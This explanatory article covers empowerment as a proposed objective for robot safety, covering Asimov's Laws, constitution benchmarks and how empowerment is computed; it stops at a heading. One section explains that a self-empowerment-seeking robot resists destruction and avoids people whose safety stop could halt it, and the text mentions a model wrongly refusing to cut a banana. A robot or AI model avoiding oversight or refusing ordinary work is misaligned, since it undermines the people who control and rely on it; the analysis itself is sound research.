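# Empowerment as an objective for safe robot behaviour

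## Why replace written rules for robots with a measure of influence?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent could change what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a video game character. Empowerment is expressed in bits, the unit of information theory. Because it depends on potential influence, a person in an open room has more empowerment than a person locked in a cupboard, even if both stand still.

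Researchers first used empowerment to generate behaviour in artificial agents that had no set task. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed using it to guide robots that share homes and workplaces with people. The Three Laws are a short list of rules from science fiction, written in plain English. Salge and Polani kept the aims of these rules but replaced the written instructions with a measure of empowerment. Their robot would estimate how its behaviour changes its own empowerment and that of the people near it, and act on the estimate. In 2017, no robot could make much use of an instruction such as "do no harm". Robots that run on language models can now make some use of it, so part of the original argument needs testing again.

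### Asimov's Laws as instructions for a machine

Isaac Asimov set out the Three Laws of Robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where obedience would break the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the first two laws. Asimov later argued that there was little new in the laws, since people want any tool to be safe, to do what its user wants and to last. Although Salge and Polani think most people would agree with the sentiment, they object to putting it into words and giving those words to a machine.

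To act on a word like "harm", a robot must work out which features of a scene are relevant to it, which is an old unsolved problem in AI. It must also connect the word to its own sensor readings, and a machine that uses, say, a laser scanner perceives the world very differently from a person. Given that difference, Salge and Polani doubted that robots and people could have a common language. They concluded that robots of 2017 could not turn a directive like "protect human life" into behaviour. The Second Law would be even harder to follow, because the robot would have to interpret any order anyone might give.

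Written rules would be a problem even for a robot that understood English perfectly. Lawyers argue in court about what counts as harm, and people have spent decades interpreting relatively simple sentences in the amendments to the US constitution. If people cannot agree on what such words mean, engineers have no agreed definition to program into a robot. Written rules can also have loopholes, and several of Asimov's own plots depend on robots interpreting the Laws in ways nobody expected.

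Ranking the Laws also causes problems, as Salge and Polani show with a thought experiment. A robot must either scratch one person slightly or allow every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful, to be destroyed. On a strict reading, the First Law takes priority however small the harm, so the robot avoids the scratch and lets the robots be destroyed. The world then loses all the work those robots would have done and all the people they would have rescued. Salge and Polani suggest that some harms are too small to justify such a loss.

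The objection that robots can't understand the rules is about the software of its day, and better software could overcome it. Ambiguity, loopholes and bad rankings are faults in the rules themselves, so they would cause problems however capable the software was.

### What a guideline would have to supply

Salge and Polani want any replacement for the Three Laws to give a robot initiative, meaning that it can generate sensible goals in situations its designers never described. The replacement should also help the robot choose between actions that achieve the same result. For example, a robot fetching a cup can go left or right around the table, but one route may block a person's way to the door. The Three Laws sort actions into permitted and forbidden, so they don't help the robot choose between two permitted routes.

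The last requirement is that safety must not depend on an off switch alone. Stopping every motor is a crude response when the robot is doing a vital job or when someone will get hurt unless it moves.

### Empowerment in plain words

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without comparing how their lives would go with and without it. People also prefer being rich to poor, healthy to sick, and free to imprisoned. On this account, what these preferences share is preparedness, since it is better, other things being equal, to keep one's options open. Empowerment is an attempt to quantify this preparedness.

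The number needs a little machinery. An agent reads the world through sensors, such as a camera or an ear, and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or muscles. Each action alters the world slightly, the alteration shows up in the sensors, and the agent acts again. This cycle is the perception-action loop. Empowerment measures how strongly the actuators can affect the sensors some number of steps later, and that number of steps is the horizon. With a horizon of three, the calculation covers the sequences of three actions open to the agent and the sensor readings each could lead to. (The exact quantity is a channel capacity, the most information that a choice of actions could carry through to the later readings.)

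An option adds to an agent's empowerment only if it makes a difference that the agent can reliably bring about and perceive. Ten buttons that all ring the same bell provide no more empowerment than one, and a button with random effects provides little. An agent with zero empowerment has no influence on anything it can sense. Salge and colleagues treat that state as equivalent to death, so an agent that seeks high empowerment will tend to avoid its own destruction without a rule requiring it.

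To calculate empowerment, an agent needs a forward model, which predicts what the agent will sense after a given action in a given situation. The model can be short-range and local, and the agent does not need a concept of harm. If a robot's forward model also covers a person, a broken leg or a locked door lowers the empowerment the robot calculates for that person. A weakness of this approach is that it misses pain that leaves all of the person's options intact.

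Most robots that learn do so by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a reward that somebody has designed for the task, such as a point for each plate it loads into a dishwasher. Empowerment is instead a form of intrinsic motivation, a term the psychologists Ryan and Deci used for doing something because it is satisfying in itself. In machines, the term covers drives that an agent can compute from its own point of view, without being given a task, and that carry over from one kind of body to another. One such drive, artificial curiosity, leads an agent to explore in order to learn. Empowerment gives an agent no reason to explore if it already has plenty of influence where it is, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

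Empowerment suits the requirements above rather well. Every situation the forward model covers gets a value, even those nobody planned for, so the robot always has some basis for acting. Engineers can add this value to an ordinary task reward, and two routes to the same cup will then score differently. Because the value applies to actions, it can favour moving over stopping where stopping would do damage.

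Salge and Polani trace the idea to several earlier thinkers. Oesterreich argued in 1979 that agents should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, a property he called *Effizienzdivergenz*, or efficiency divergence. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster proposed a similar maxim: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." In his 1975 work on helplessness, Seligman argued that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random effects or none.

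Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned the idea into a quantity, called empowerment, in 2005. Their interest was biological. A bacterium that seeks sugar, a chimpanzee that seeks rank in its group and a person who saves money all become more able to act on the world. They reasoned that because evolution gives organisms very sparse feedback, it might equip them with a general sense of how much they can do instead of a separate instinct for every circumstance. This remains a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that work on empowerment did not yet amount to a conclusive argument for it.

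Salge and Polani's claims for robots were also modest. They developed three versions of the measure to stand in roughly for the Laws: the robot's influence, the person's influence, and the person's influence on the robot. They said they were not offering a complete and sufficient account of ethical robot behaviour and did not expect to reproduce exactly what the Laws would require. They treated safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job, as considerations that shape how it does that job.

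### Robots that can read the rules

In 2009 roboticists explained why nobody could build Asimov's Laws into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and reply that nobody has to program such rules any more. A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, can serve as the robot's high-level controller, and the engineer simply places a list of rules in front of each request. They call this list a constitution.

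The ASIMOV benchmark tests how well this works. One part starts with photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model suggests a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. The model then writes instructions that would be fine or terrible depending on the context. Another part draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and a third part contains dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The benchmark has 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for training. The evaluation set has 2,273, of which 1,140 have human labels.

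The model has to say whether an instruction violates the constitution. Its score, which Sermanet and colleagues call alignment, is the share of cases in which its answer agrees with people's view of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing gets about half right. They also ran an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to swap its notions of good and bad while still keeping strictly to the constitution. Whatever accuracy survives that instruction should come from the text of the rules. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024:

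| Rules in the prompt | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution (128 rules) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the Three Laws add 1.5 points to the model's score. The comparison is rough because, without a constitution, the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. A constitution that said only "Do no harm" reached 86.3%, slightly more than Asimov's three sentences. On the hospital part of the benchmark, the Laws raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0% and lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%, but with only 319 instructions, these shifts reflect a handful of answers. Most of the understanding evidently comes from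 the model, and the rules add little unless somebody corrupts the model's judgment of good and bad.

A machine that is given only a rule against harm, and agrees with people in about six cases out of seven, has a concept of harm that is good enough for practical use. This seriously weakens Salge and Polani's 2017 argument, because their objection that robots cannot understand such rules no longer holds in the form they gave it.

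Some of this ability carries over from text to physical situations. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures, each with a physical limit on the robot. Five people rated each scenario and each video. Three leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) correctly named the likeliest injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They found it harder to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, and the top models scored 74% on that task. Accuracy also dropped when the danger appeared on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less.

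Models did worst with pictures. A model might be told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms per arm, must use both arms for anything heavier and can lift nothing over 20 kilograms. It then had to point to the objects within those limits. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often where the shape or type of the gripper mattered. They could process the written limits without connecting them to the robot's own hand, which is close to Salge and Polani's point that a robot's perspective differs from a person's.

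Training seems able to narrow this gap. Jindal and colleagues trained one of Google's robotics models on only 200 further examples, which brought its violation rate below that of every major model they compared it with. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer model is better than both its predecessor and other companies' models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, though Google ran these tests itself.

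### What reading does not settle

Sermanet and colleagues tested their system on a live video call, with a knife and a banana on a table. The model once allowed the banana to be cut, but another time it objected, mistaking the banana for a fragile item covered by an entry in its constitution. It also objected to cutting an egg, under an entry about harm to living things. The objection to the banana was a lapse of common sense, but Sermanet and colleagues do not call the objection to the egg a mistake, since people disagree about it. Better comprehension will not remove this kind of ambiguity, which Salge and Polani also found in the courts.

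Rules can also still conflict, even now that robots can understand them. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to collect a vital fuel but senses danger to itself at the source. The Second Law requires it to obey and the Third Law requires it to protect itself, so it runs in circles until a human walks into danger and the First Law overrides both. A constitution with 128 rules has many more pairs that could conflict. Sermanet and colleagues screen each new rule for ethical conflicts before adding it, but they leave detecting conflicts across a whole constitution to future work.

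Written rules can also fail in situations nobody foresaw. A robot that took the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery begins by injuring the patient. To catch such cases in advance, Sermanet and colleagues have a language model invent a scenario that breaks a rule, write an amendment, and repeat. Five rounds raised one generated constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but the same process lowered the score of Asimov's Laws, as the table shows. The top-scoring constitution runs to about 298,000 characters, which is slow for a robot to process and a lot for a person to check. Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution is perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future, and that rules work only alongside a model with the common sense to interpret them. For example, one generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without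 adult supervision, which they note a hospital might actually want.

A constitution used this way also acts as a filter, passing or blocking instructions that come from elsewhere. It gives the robot no initiative of its own and no way to choose between two instructions that both pass. Google's engineers treat it as one layer among several. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier generation of the models, describes layers ranging from reasoning about meaning down to collision avoidance. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the software that moves the robot, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Asking for help is reasonable in an unforeseen situation if someone is available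 and the robot has time to wait.

The most concrete safety behaviour that Hansen and Xu describe is still a stop, in which the model halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. Google DeepMind cautions on its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, that detecting people in this way is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and tells users in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work. *ARC* (2026), an outside proposal for governing robots at work, rates ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, on the grounds that testing a model does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

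Empowerment avoids some of the problems with written rules. It doesn't need interpreting, and a robot can compute it for any situation its forward model can predict, even if nobody wrote a rule for that situation. But the three versions of the measure can favour different actions, so somebody still has to weigh them against each other. Salge and Polani admit that a strict ranking would fail here too, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny gain in the person's empowerment and would neglect everything else to get it. Choosing which sensors to model also requires human judgement. An agent that senses only its position will value only mobility, so the engineer who decides which of a person's senses to model also decides which of that person's abilities the robot will protect.

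## How is empowerment defined and computed?

The mathematics of empowerment comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which describes how much information a sender can get through to a receiver when the channel between them may garble the message. In empowerment, the agent's actions are the message sent, and its later sensor readings are the message received. If someone who saw only the readings could work out which actions the agent had taken, the agent has a lot of influence over what it perceives.

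### From uncertainty to capacity

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair choice among eight things has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. For a sensor reading S the formula is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of a particular reading s and the sum runs over all possible readings. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains, on average, once the action A is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

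I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Mutual information is the average number of bits one learns about the sensor reading from knowing the action. Suppose an agent has two switches, each of which lights a different lamp. If it presses them equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it always presses the left switch, the mutual information is zero, because there was never any doubt about which lamp would light. The right switch still works, though, and the agent could have pressed it.

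Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could give, which for the two switches is 1 bit whatever the agent usually does. Empowerment over a single time step is the capacity from the agent's action to its next reading:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | r)

Here r is the state of the world at time t, including where the agent is. Aₜ is the action at that time and Sₜ₊₁ is the reading one step later. The term p(a) stands for a list of probabilities, one for each available action, and "max over p(a)" means taking the list that makes the mutual information largest. With a horizon of n steps, the formula becomes

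E(r) = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ | r)

Now a is a sequence of n actions, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The calculation uses only the reading after the last action.

To evaluate these formulas, the agent needs its forward model, which supplies p(s | a, r), the probability of reading s after action a in state r. This probability must reflect the effect of taking the action, and records of past behaviour can be misleading about that. If an agent opens its umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds, its records will show that rain tends to follow opening the umbrella. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which in this example means making the agent open the umbrella at arbitrary moments and checking whether rain follows.

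### Counting cells on a grid

Without noise, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is largest when every reachable reading is equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

Suppose, for example, that an agent on a square grid senses only its own position. At each step it can stay or move north, south, east or west, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. With a horizon of two steps, it can choose from 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences.

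| Starting position | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Long corridor, one cell wide | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Walled in on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits |

On open floor the 25 sequences lead to only 13 cells, because different sequences often end in the same cell. For example, going north and then south has the same result as staying put twice. Since the scale is logarithmic, an agent has to double the number of cells it can reach to gain one bit.

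The horizon affects which places differ in empowerment. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a sealed 3-by-3-cell room has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, because both can reach 5 cells. With two steps, the agent in the room can reach 9 cells and the one in the field 13. A very long horizon can also hide differences. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world.

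### Why random outcomes do not count

Now suppose an agent has one button to turn a lamp on and another to turn it off, and in 10% of cases the lamp does the opposite. If the agent uses both buttons equally often, which is the best choice here, the lamp is on half the time and H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits.

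If the lamp does the opposite half the time, knowing what the agent did with the button doesn't help predict the lamp's state, and empowerment is zero. The lamp still goes on and off as much as before, but none of that variety comes from the agent. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda for self-organising agents, explains that H(S) rewards a variety of outcomes and H(S | A) subtracts whatever the agent cannot predict. If the lamp did the opposite every time, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because the agent could again reliably choose the lamp's state.

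Calculated empowerment falls when the forward model's predictions of an action's outcome are uncertain. Salge and Polani note that it makes no difference whether the uncertainty comes from an unpredictable world or a badly trained model. A robot that is still learning its forward model will therefore underestimate its empowerment in places it cannot yet predict well, and a robot that seeks its own empowerment tends to avoid people it cannot predict.

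### Having an option without using it

The agent uses the probabilities that achieve the capacity only to score each state, not to choose its actions. Salge and Polani explain this with an agent near a cliff. Jumping off would lead to a sensor reading that no other action produces, so the capacity calculation gives jumping some probability, and having that option raises the value of standing near the edge. But an agent at the bottom has little empowerment, because it is broken or faces a long climb. The agent therefore favours states where it could jump, but does not jump. If its footing is uncertain, it also keeps a little way back from the edge in case it falls. This behaviour depends on a forward model that correctly predicts the effects of going over the cliff.

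The agent usually chooses its actions greedily. It computes the empowerment of the state that each available action would lead to, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment, weighted by how likely each state is.

On the grid, an agent in a corner can reach 6 cells within two steps. Moving one cell along either wall raises this to 8, so the agent makes that move. Its best next move is away from the wall, which raises the count to 11, and two further moves raise it to 12 and then 13. Once the agent is at least two cells from every wall, no neighbouring cell has a higher count, so it has no reason to move further.

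The greedy rule takes little computation because it looks only one move ahead, but this can also leave the agent stuck in a state with less empowerment than it could reach. If a small room leads through a long corridor to a large hall, the agent will stay in the room because each corridor cell has lower empowerment than the room. An agent could instead compute the empowerment of every state in the world and plan a route to the best one, but Salge and Polani call this infeasible in general.

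The difference between having influence and exercising it has caused some confusion in later work. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the capacity "potential empowerment" and the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves "effective empowerment". In their example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, where it has the most routes available, while an agent that maximises effective empowerment sets off down one route or another. Salge and Polani's proposal concerns potential empowerment.

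### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are noisy, counting reachable cells no longer works, and the agent has to search for the best action probabilities. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm of 1972. For N actions, or N sequences of actions, it works as follows.

1. Give every action the same probability, 1/N.
2. For each action aᵥ, compute how distinctive its results are: dᵥ = Σ p(s | aᵥ, r) log₂ [p(s | aᵥ, r) / p(s | r)]. The sum runs over all readings s, and p(s | r) is the probability of s averaged over all actions at their current probabilities.
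3. Average the dᵥ, weighting each by the probability of its action. This is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has barely changed since the last round.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power dᵥ, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and go back to step 2.

An action gains probability when it produces results that the other actions rarely produce. On the open floor, for example, five of the 25 sequences end where they began, while only one ends two cells to the north. Giving all sequences equal probability therefore yields an estimate of 3.54 bits. The first update shifts probability towards sequences that end in rarely reached cells. This makes all 13 cells equally likely and raises the estimate to the true value of 3.70 bits.

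Noise makes the search for the best action probabilities longer. Suppose an agent can either leave a lamp off or press a faulty button that lights it half the time. If it chooses each action with equal probability, the estimated empowerment is 0.311 bits. After one update, the probabilities are about 54% for leaving the lamp off and 46% for pressing the button, and the estimate rises to 0.317 bits. Further updates bring the probabilities towards 60% and 40%, and the estimate towards the channel capacity of 0.322 bits.

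The algorithm reliably finds the maximum because the problem has only one peak. Every action must start with a probability above zero, since the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them and cannot raise a zero. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still uses the algorithm, and points out that each state is a separate problem. Solving one state does not help with its neighbour, and a greedy agent has to solve the problem for each candidate next state every time it moves.

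The greater difficulty is the number of sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon:

| Horizon | Sequences of five moves | Cells within reach on open floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 25 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| 20 steps | about 95 trillion | 841 |

A robot has many more than five actions. An arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or hold still, has 2,187 actions per step and more than 10 billion sequences over three steps.

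### Sampling and pruning

The table also suggests a way to reduce the computation, because nearly all of the sequences are redundant. The simplest shortcut is to try a random sample, for which Salge and Polani cite *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). They warn that this works well only if the states are discrete, the results are certain and the possible outcomes do not spread out too far. On open floor, only one of the 9.8 million ten-step sequences ends ten cells to the north. A random sample will almost certainly miss that cell and most of the other distant ones, so the estimate will be too low.

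Anthony and colleagues proposed a more selective method in 2011, called "impoverished empowerment". The agent computes all action sequences over a short horizon and keeps only a limited number, those that contribute most to its empowerment. It then extends each of these by another short horizon and repeats the selection. Salge and colleagues explain that a little noise in the model helps, because it blurs neighbouring end points together and so favours sequences that end far apart. The method assumes that the sequences that look best early on also lead to the best options later, so the agent will miss a door that lies beyond an end point it discarded.

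### Continuous movement

Real motors and sensors vary continuously. If an agent could set a motor to any real number and read the result back perfectly, it could transmit unlimited information in the decimal places, and its empowerment would be infinite. Only noise makes the measure finite, so anyone who applies it to a noiseless simulation has to decide how much noise to add.

One option is to cut the continuous range into bins and treat each bin as a cell. The bin boundaries then create artificial differences in empowerment between positions. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move 0.2 units along a line while its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can end up in either of two bins, and at 1.0 it stays in the same bin whatever it does, although the line is the same everywhere. If the bins are very fine and the data are sparse, every action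 may appear to have a unique result, and empowerment then reaches its maximum in every state.

In 2011, Jung, Polani and Stone avoided bins by simulating multiple outcomes for each action and averaging over them inside the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. This Monte Carlo method needs a noise model that gives the probability of one action producing another action's outcome. They used Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The method accepts almost any dynamics, but it was so slow that they had to run all of their applications offline.

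A much faster approximation assumes that, for small movements, sensor readings change in proportion to motor commands:

S = GA + Z

In this formula, A is the list of all motor commands up to the horizon, S is the list of readings at the end, G is a table of how strongly each command affects each reading, and Z is Gaussian noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates G from how the outcome would change if the agent departed slightly from doing nothing. The paper also limits the total power of the commands to P, because otherwise the agent could make the noise negligible with ever larger movements.

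A standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits G into separate directions of influence that do not interfere with each other. If direction i has gain σᵢ and the noise is scaled to a variance of 1, then

E = max over P₁, P₂, … of Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the power spent on direction i and the Pᵢ may add up to no more than P. The best division comes from a procedure called water-filling. Power goes to the direction with the highest gain until the returns there have fallen to what the next direction offers. From then on the two share any further power, and others join in the same way.

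The choice of the power limit P can reverse the ranking of two states and so change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has one direction of influence with a gain of 2 in the first state, and two directions with a gain of 1.5 each in the second. With a power limit of 0.1, the first state has an empowerment of 0.24 bits and the second 0.15. With a limit of 10, they have 2.68 and 3.61. Salge and colleagues saw this kind of reversal with a simulated pendulum. At low power, hanging straight down had low empowerment. At higher power, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around that position, and the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up.

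The linear approximation also captures sudden changes poorly. If a robot gains a new ability only when its hand touches a box, a linear estimate made just before contact may barely reflect that ability. A limit on average power also suits a radio transmitter better than a robot joint, which has a hard stop at each end of its range.

Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, raise the further objection that this method measures influence as if the robot were doing nothing, when in fact it is acting. Their controller simulates many candidate sequences of commands and computes empowerment from small variations around each one. It carries out the first command of the chosen sequence, then plans again. The planned behaviour and the hypothetical variations therefore belong to one distribution, and the calculation needs only first derivatives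 of the dynamics, whereas the usual controller needs second derivatives. In simulation, a one-legged hopper dropped on the ground recovered and settled into a stable crouch without any reward for getting up. The usual method failed to stabilise it.

### Estimates from neural networks

Neural networks can do parts of the calculation. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged Blahut-Arimoto too slow for a robot to use while it moves. They used a network to predict the mean and spread of the next state, and passed the spread of the actions through the same network to calculate the effect of averaging over all actions. This method requires Gaussian distributions and statistically independent components. They tested it only on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they already knew.

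Another family of methods trains a network to guess, from what happened, which actions the agent took. If the network guesses well, the actions must have left a clear mark on the world. In symbols, the method maximises the average of

log₂ q(a | s, r) − log₂ p(a | r)

where q is the network's guess and p(a | r) is the probability with which the agent chose the sequence. This average can never exceed the true mutual information, so it is called a variational lower bound. Mohamed and Rezende used such a bound for empowerment in 2015. It needs no explicit forward model, only experience, which makes it attractive for complicated robots. But a low score may mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network is a poor guesser. If the network guesses worse in some states than in others, the agent will be drawn to the states that the network happens to understand.

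Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) add in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that these bounds need a lot of data and are often unstable in training. In their comparisons, the bounds gave the right pattern of high and low empowerment for simple systems but not for some more complicated ones. Their method learns a compressed description of observations and actions in which the linear formula above holds, then applies water-filling. It worked even from camera images of a simulated pendulum. They call the estimate unbiased, but that can be true only to the extent that the learned description is linear with Gaussian noise.

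Some estimators omit the maximisation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a direct calculation that counts how often each recorded action led to each later state and computes the mutual information from those counts. Several baseline methods in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) likewise measure information under whatever behaviour produced the data. The resulting figures cannot exceed the capacity and may be far below it. If someone sits in an armchair all afternoon beside an unlocked door, the records contain almost no information, and a robot relying on them would calculate that locking the door has almost no effect on that person's empowerment. As far as Ji and colleagues know, there is no scalable way yet to maximise the potential form in high-dimensional continuous settings, where most robots operate.

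### Reacting along the way

All the formulas so far are open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without observing anything until the end. This keeps the calculation simple because each sequence can be treated as a single action. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on what the agent observes after earlier ones.

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random. After red, the left button opens a door and the right button shuts it. After green, the buttons are reversed. The agent's final sensor reading shows only whether the door is open. If the agent must choose a button before the flash, its open-loop empowerment is zero, because either button opens the door half the time. If it can wait for the flash, it can open or shut the door at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

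Capdepuy proposed measuring this with directed information, a version of mutual information that allows for feedback. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets his formula beside the original one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, apply the idea to a person whom a robot is meant to help:

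E(r) = max of Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps t = 1 to n, and each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give. The maximum is over all strategies in which each action may depend on everything up to that point. In the lamp example, the first step contributes nothing, since the agent cannot affect the flash, and the second contributes 1 bit.

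The closed-loop value is always at least as large as the open-loop one, because the strategies it covers include fixed sequences and it counts influence on everything that happens along the way, not only on the end point. On the open floor, the 25 two-step sequences trace 25 different paths to their 13 cells, so the closed-loop value is 4.64 bits instead of 3.70. This is the maximum possible, n times log₂ of the number of actions. In the corridor there are 9 paths, and the value rises from 2.32 bits to 3.17. A value in bits therefore means little unless the version of the formula is stated.

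In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that accounting for feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require much more computation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) instead treats directed information as the appropriate starting point because it is more general. The older view seems reasonable for a lone agent on an unchanging grid. But a person crossing a busy kitchen constantly adjusts their path, and a robot that estimated their empowerment as if they could not react to what they see would underestimate what they can do.

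## How do three versions of the measure stand in for the Three Laws?

When a person and a robot share a room, each has a perception-action loop with its own sensors and actions, and each can change what the other perceives. Salge and Polani identify three channels in this arrangement. They use the same formula for all three and change only which actions and sensors go into it.

| Version | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law it stands in for |
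|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the person's | the person's | First: do not harm people or let them come to harm |
| Transfer empowerment | the person's | the robot's | Second: obey people |
| Robot empowerment | the robot's | the robot's | Third: protect yourself |

In all three cases the robot does the maximising, and the person does not have to maximise anything. The robot cannot choose the person's actions, but its choices about where to stand, what to move and how to react affect how much the person can do.

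### Robot empowerment and self-preservation

Robot empowerment, the original form of the measure, already leads an agent to avoid its own destruction. The Third Law requires only that the robot protect its existence, but robot empowerment also rises when a robot in no danger gains influence, for example by getting another key.

A robot that computes robot empowerment also treats people like any other part of the environment. If a safety mechanism stops the robot whenever someone comes close, its empowerment near people drops to zero and it will tend to avoid them. It might approach a person who repairs or recharges it, if its horizon is long enough to include the benefit. Without such a benefit, Salge and Polani expect the robot to drift away from people over time.

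### Human empowerment and protection

The First Law forbids both injuring people and standing by while they come to harm. Human empowerment covers both with one number. The robot compares what the person could do after each of its possible actions, including doing nothing. The person's empowerment falls if the robot pins them against a wall or fails to catch a shelf that is about to trap them.

Suppose a person stands in a long corridor, one cell wide, and the robot looks two steps ahead. With nothing in the way, the person can reach 5 cells, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. If the robot stands in the next cell, it blocks one side, and the person can reach only 3 cells, or 1.58 bits. From two cells away, the robot leaves the person 4 cells, or 2 bits, and from three cells away it makes no difference. A robot that maximises human empowerment will therefore back off to three cells away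 and stop.

These figures assume that the robot stays still while the person walks. If it reliably moved back as the person approached, it would leave all 5 cells open even if it started in the cell next to the person. The person's empowerment therefore depends on how the robot will behave as well as on where it stands.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses human empowerment to discourage a navigating robot from getting too close to people or interfering with what they are doing.

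Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to clear a harmless obstacle out of someone's path, which the First Law does not require, but it misses any harm that lies beyond the robot's time horizon. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to limit damage later. A robot with a short horizon would count the restriction as a loss but leave out the later benefit. Salge and Polani consider the measure best suited to short-term interactions with immediate consequences.

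The robot also has to recognise that a person is in the scene and have a model of what that person can do and perceive, neither of which it needs for its own empowerment. Salge and Polani accept that this is difficult but argue that a rough model would be enough to start with and would carry over to many situations.

### Transfer empowerment and responsiveness

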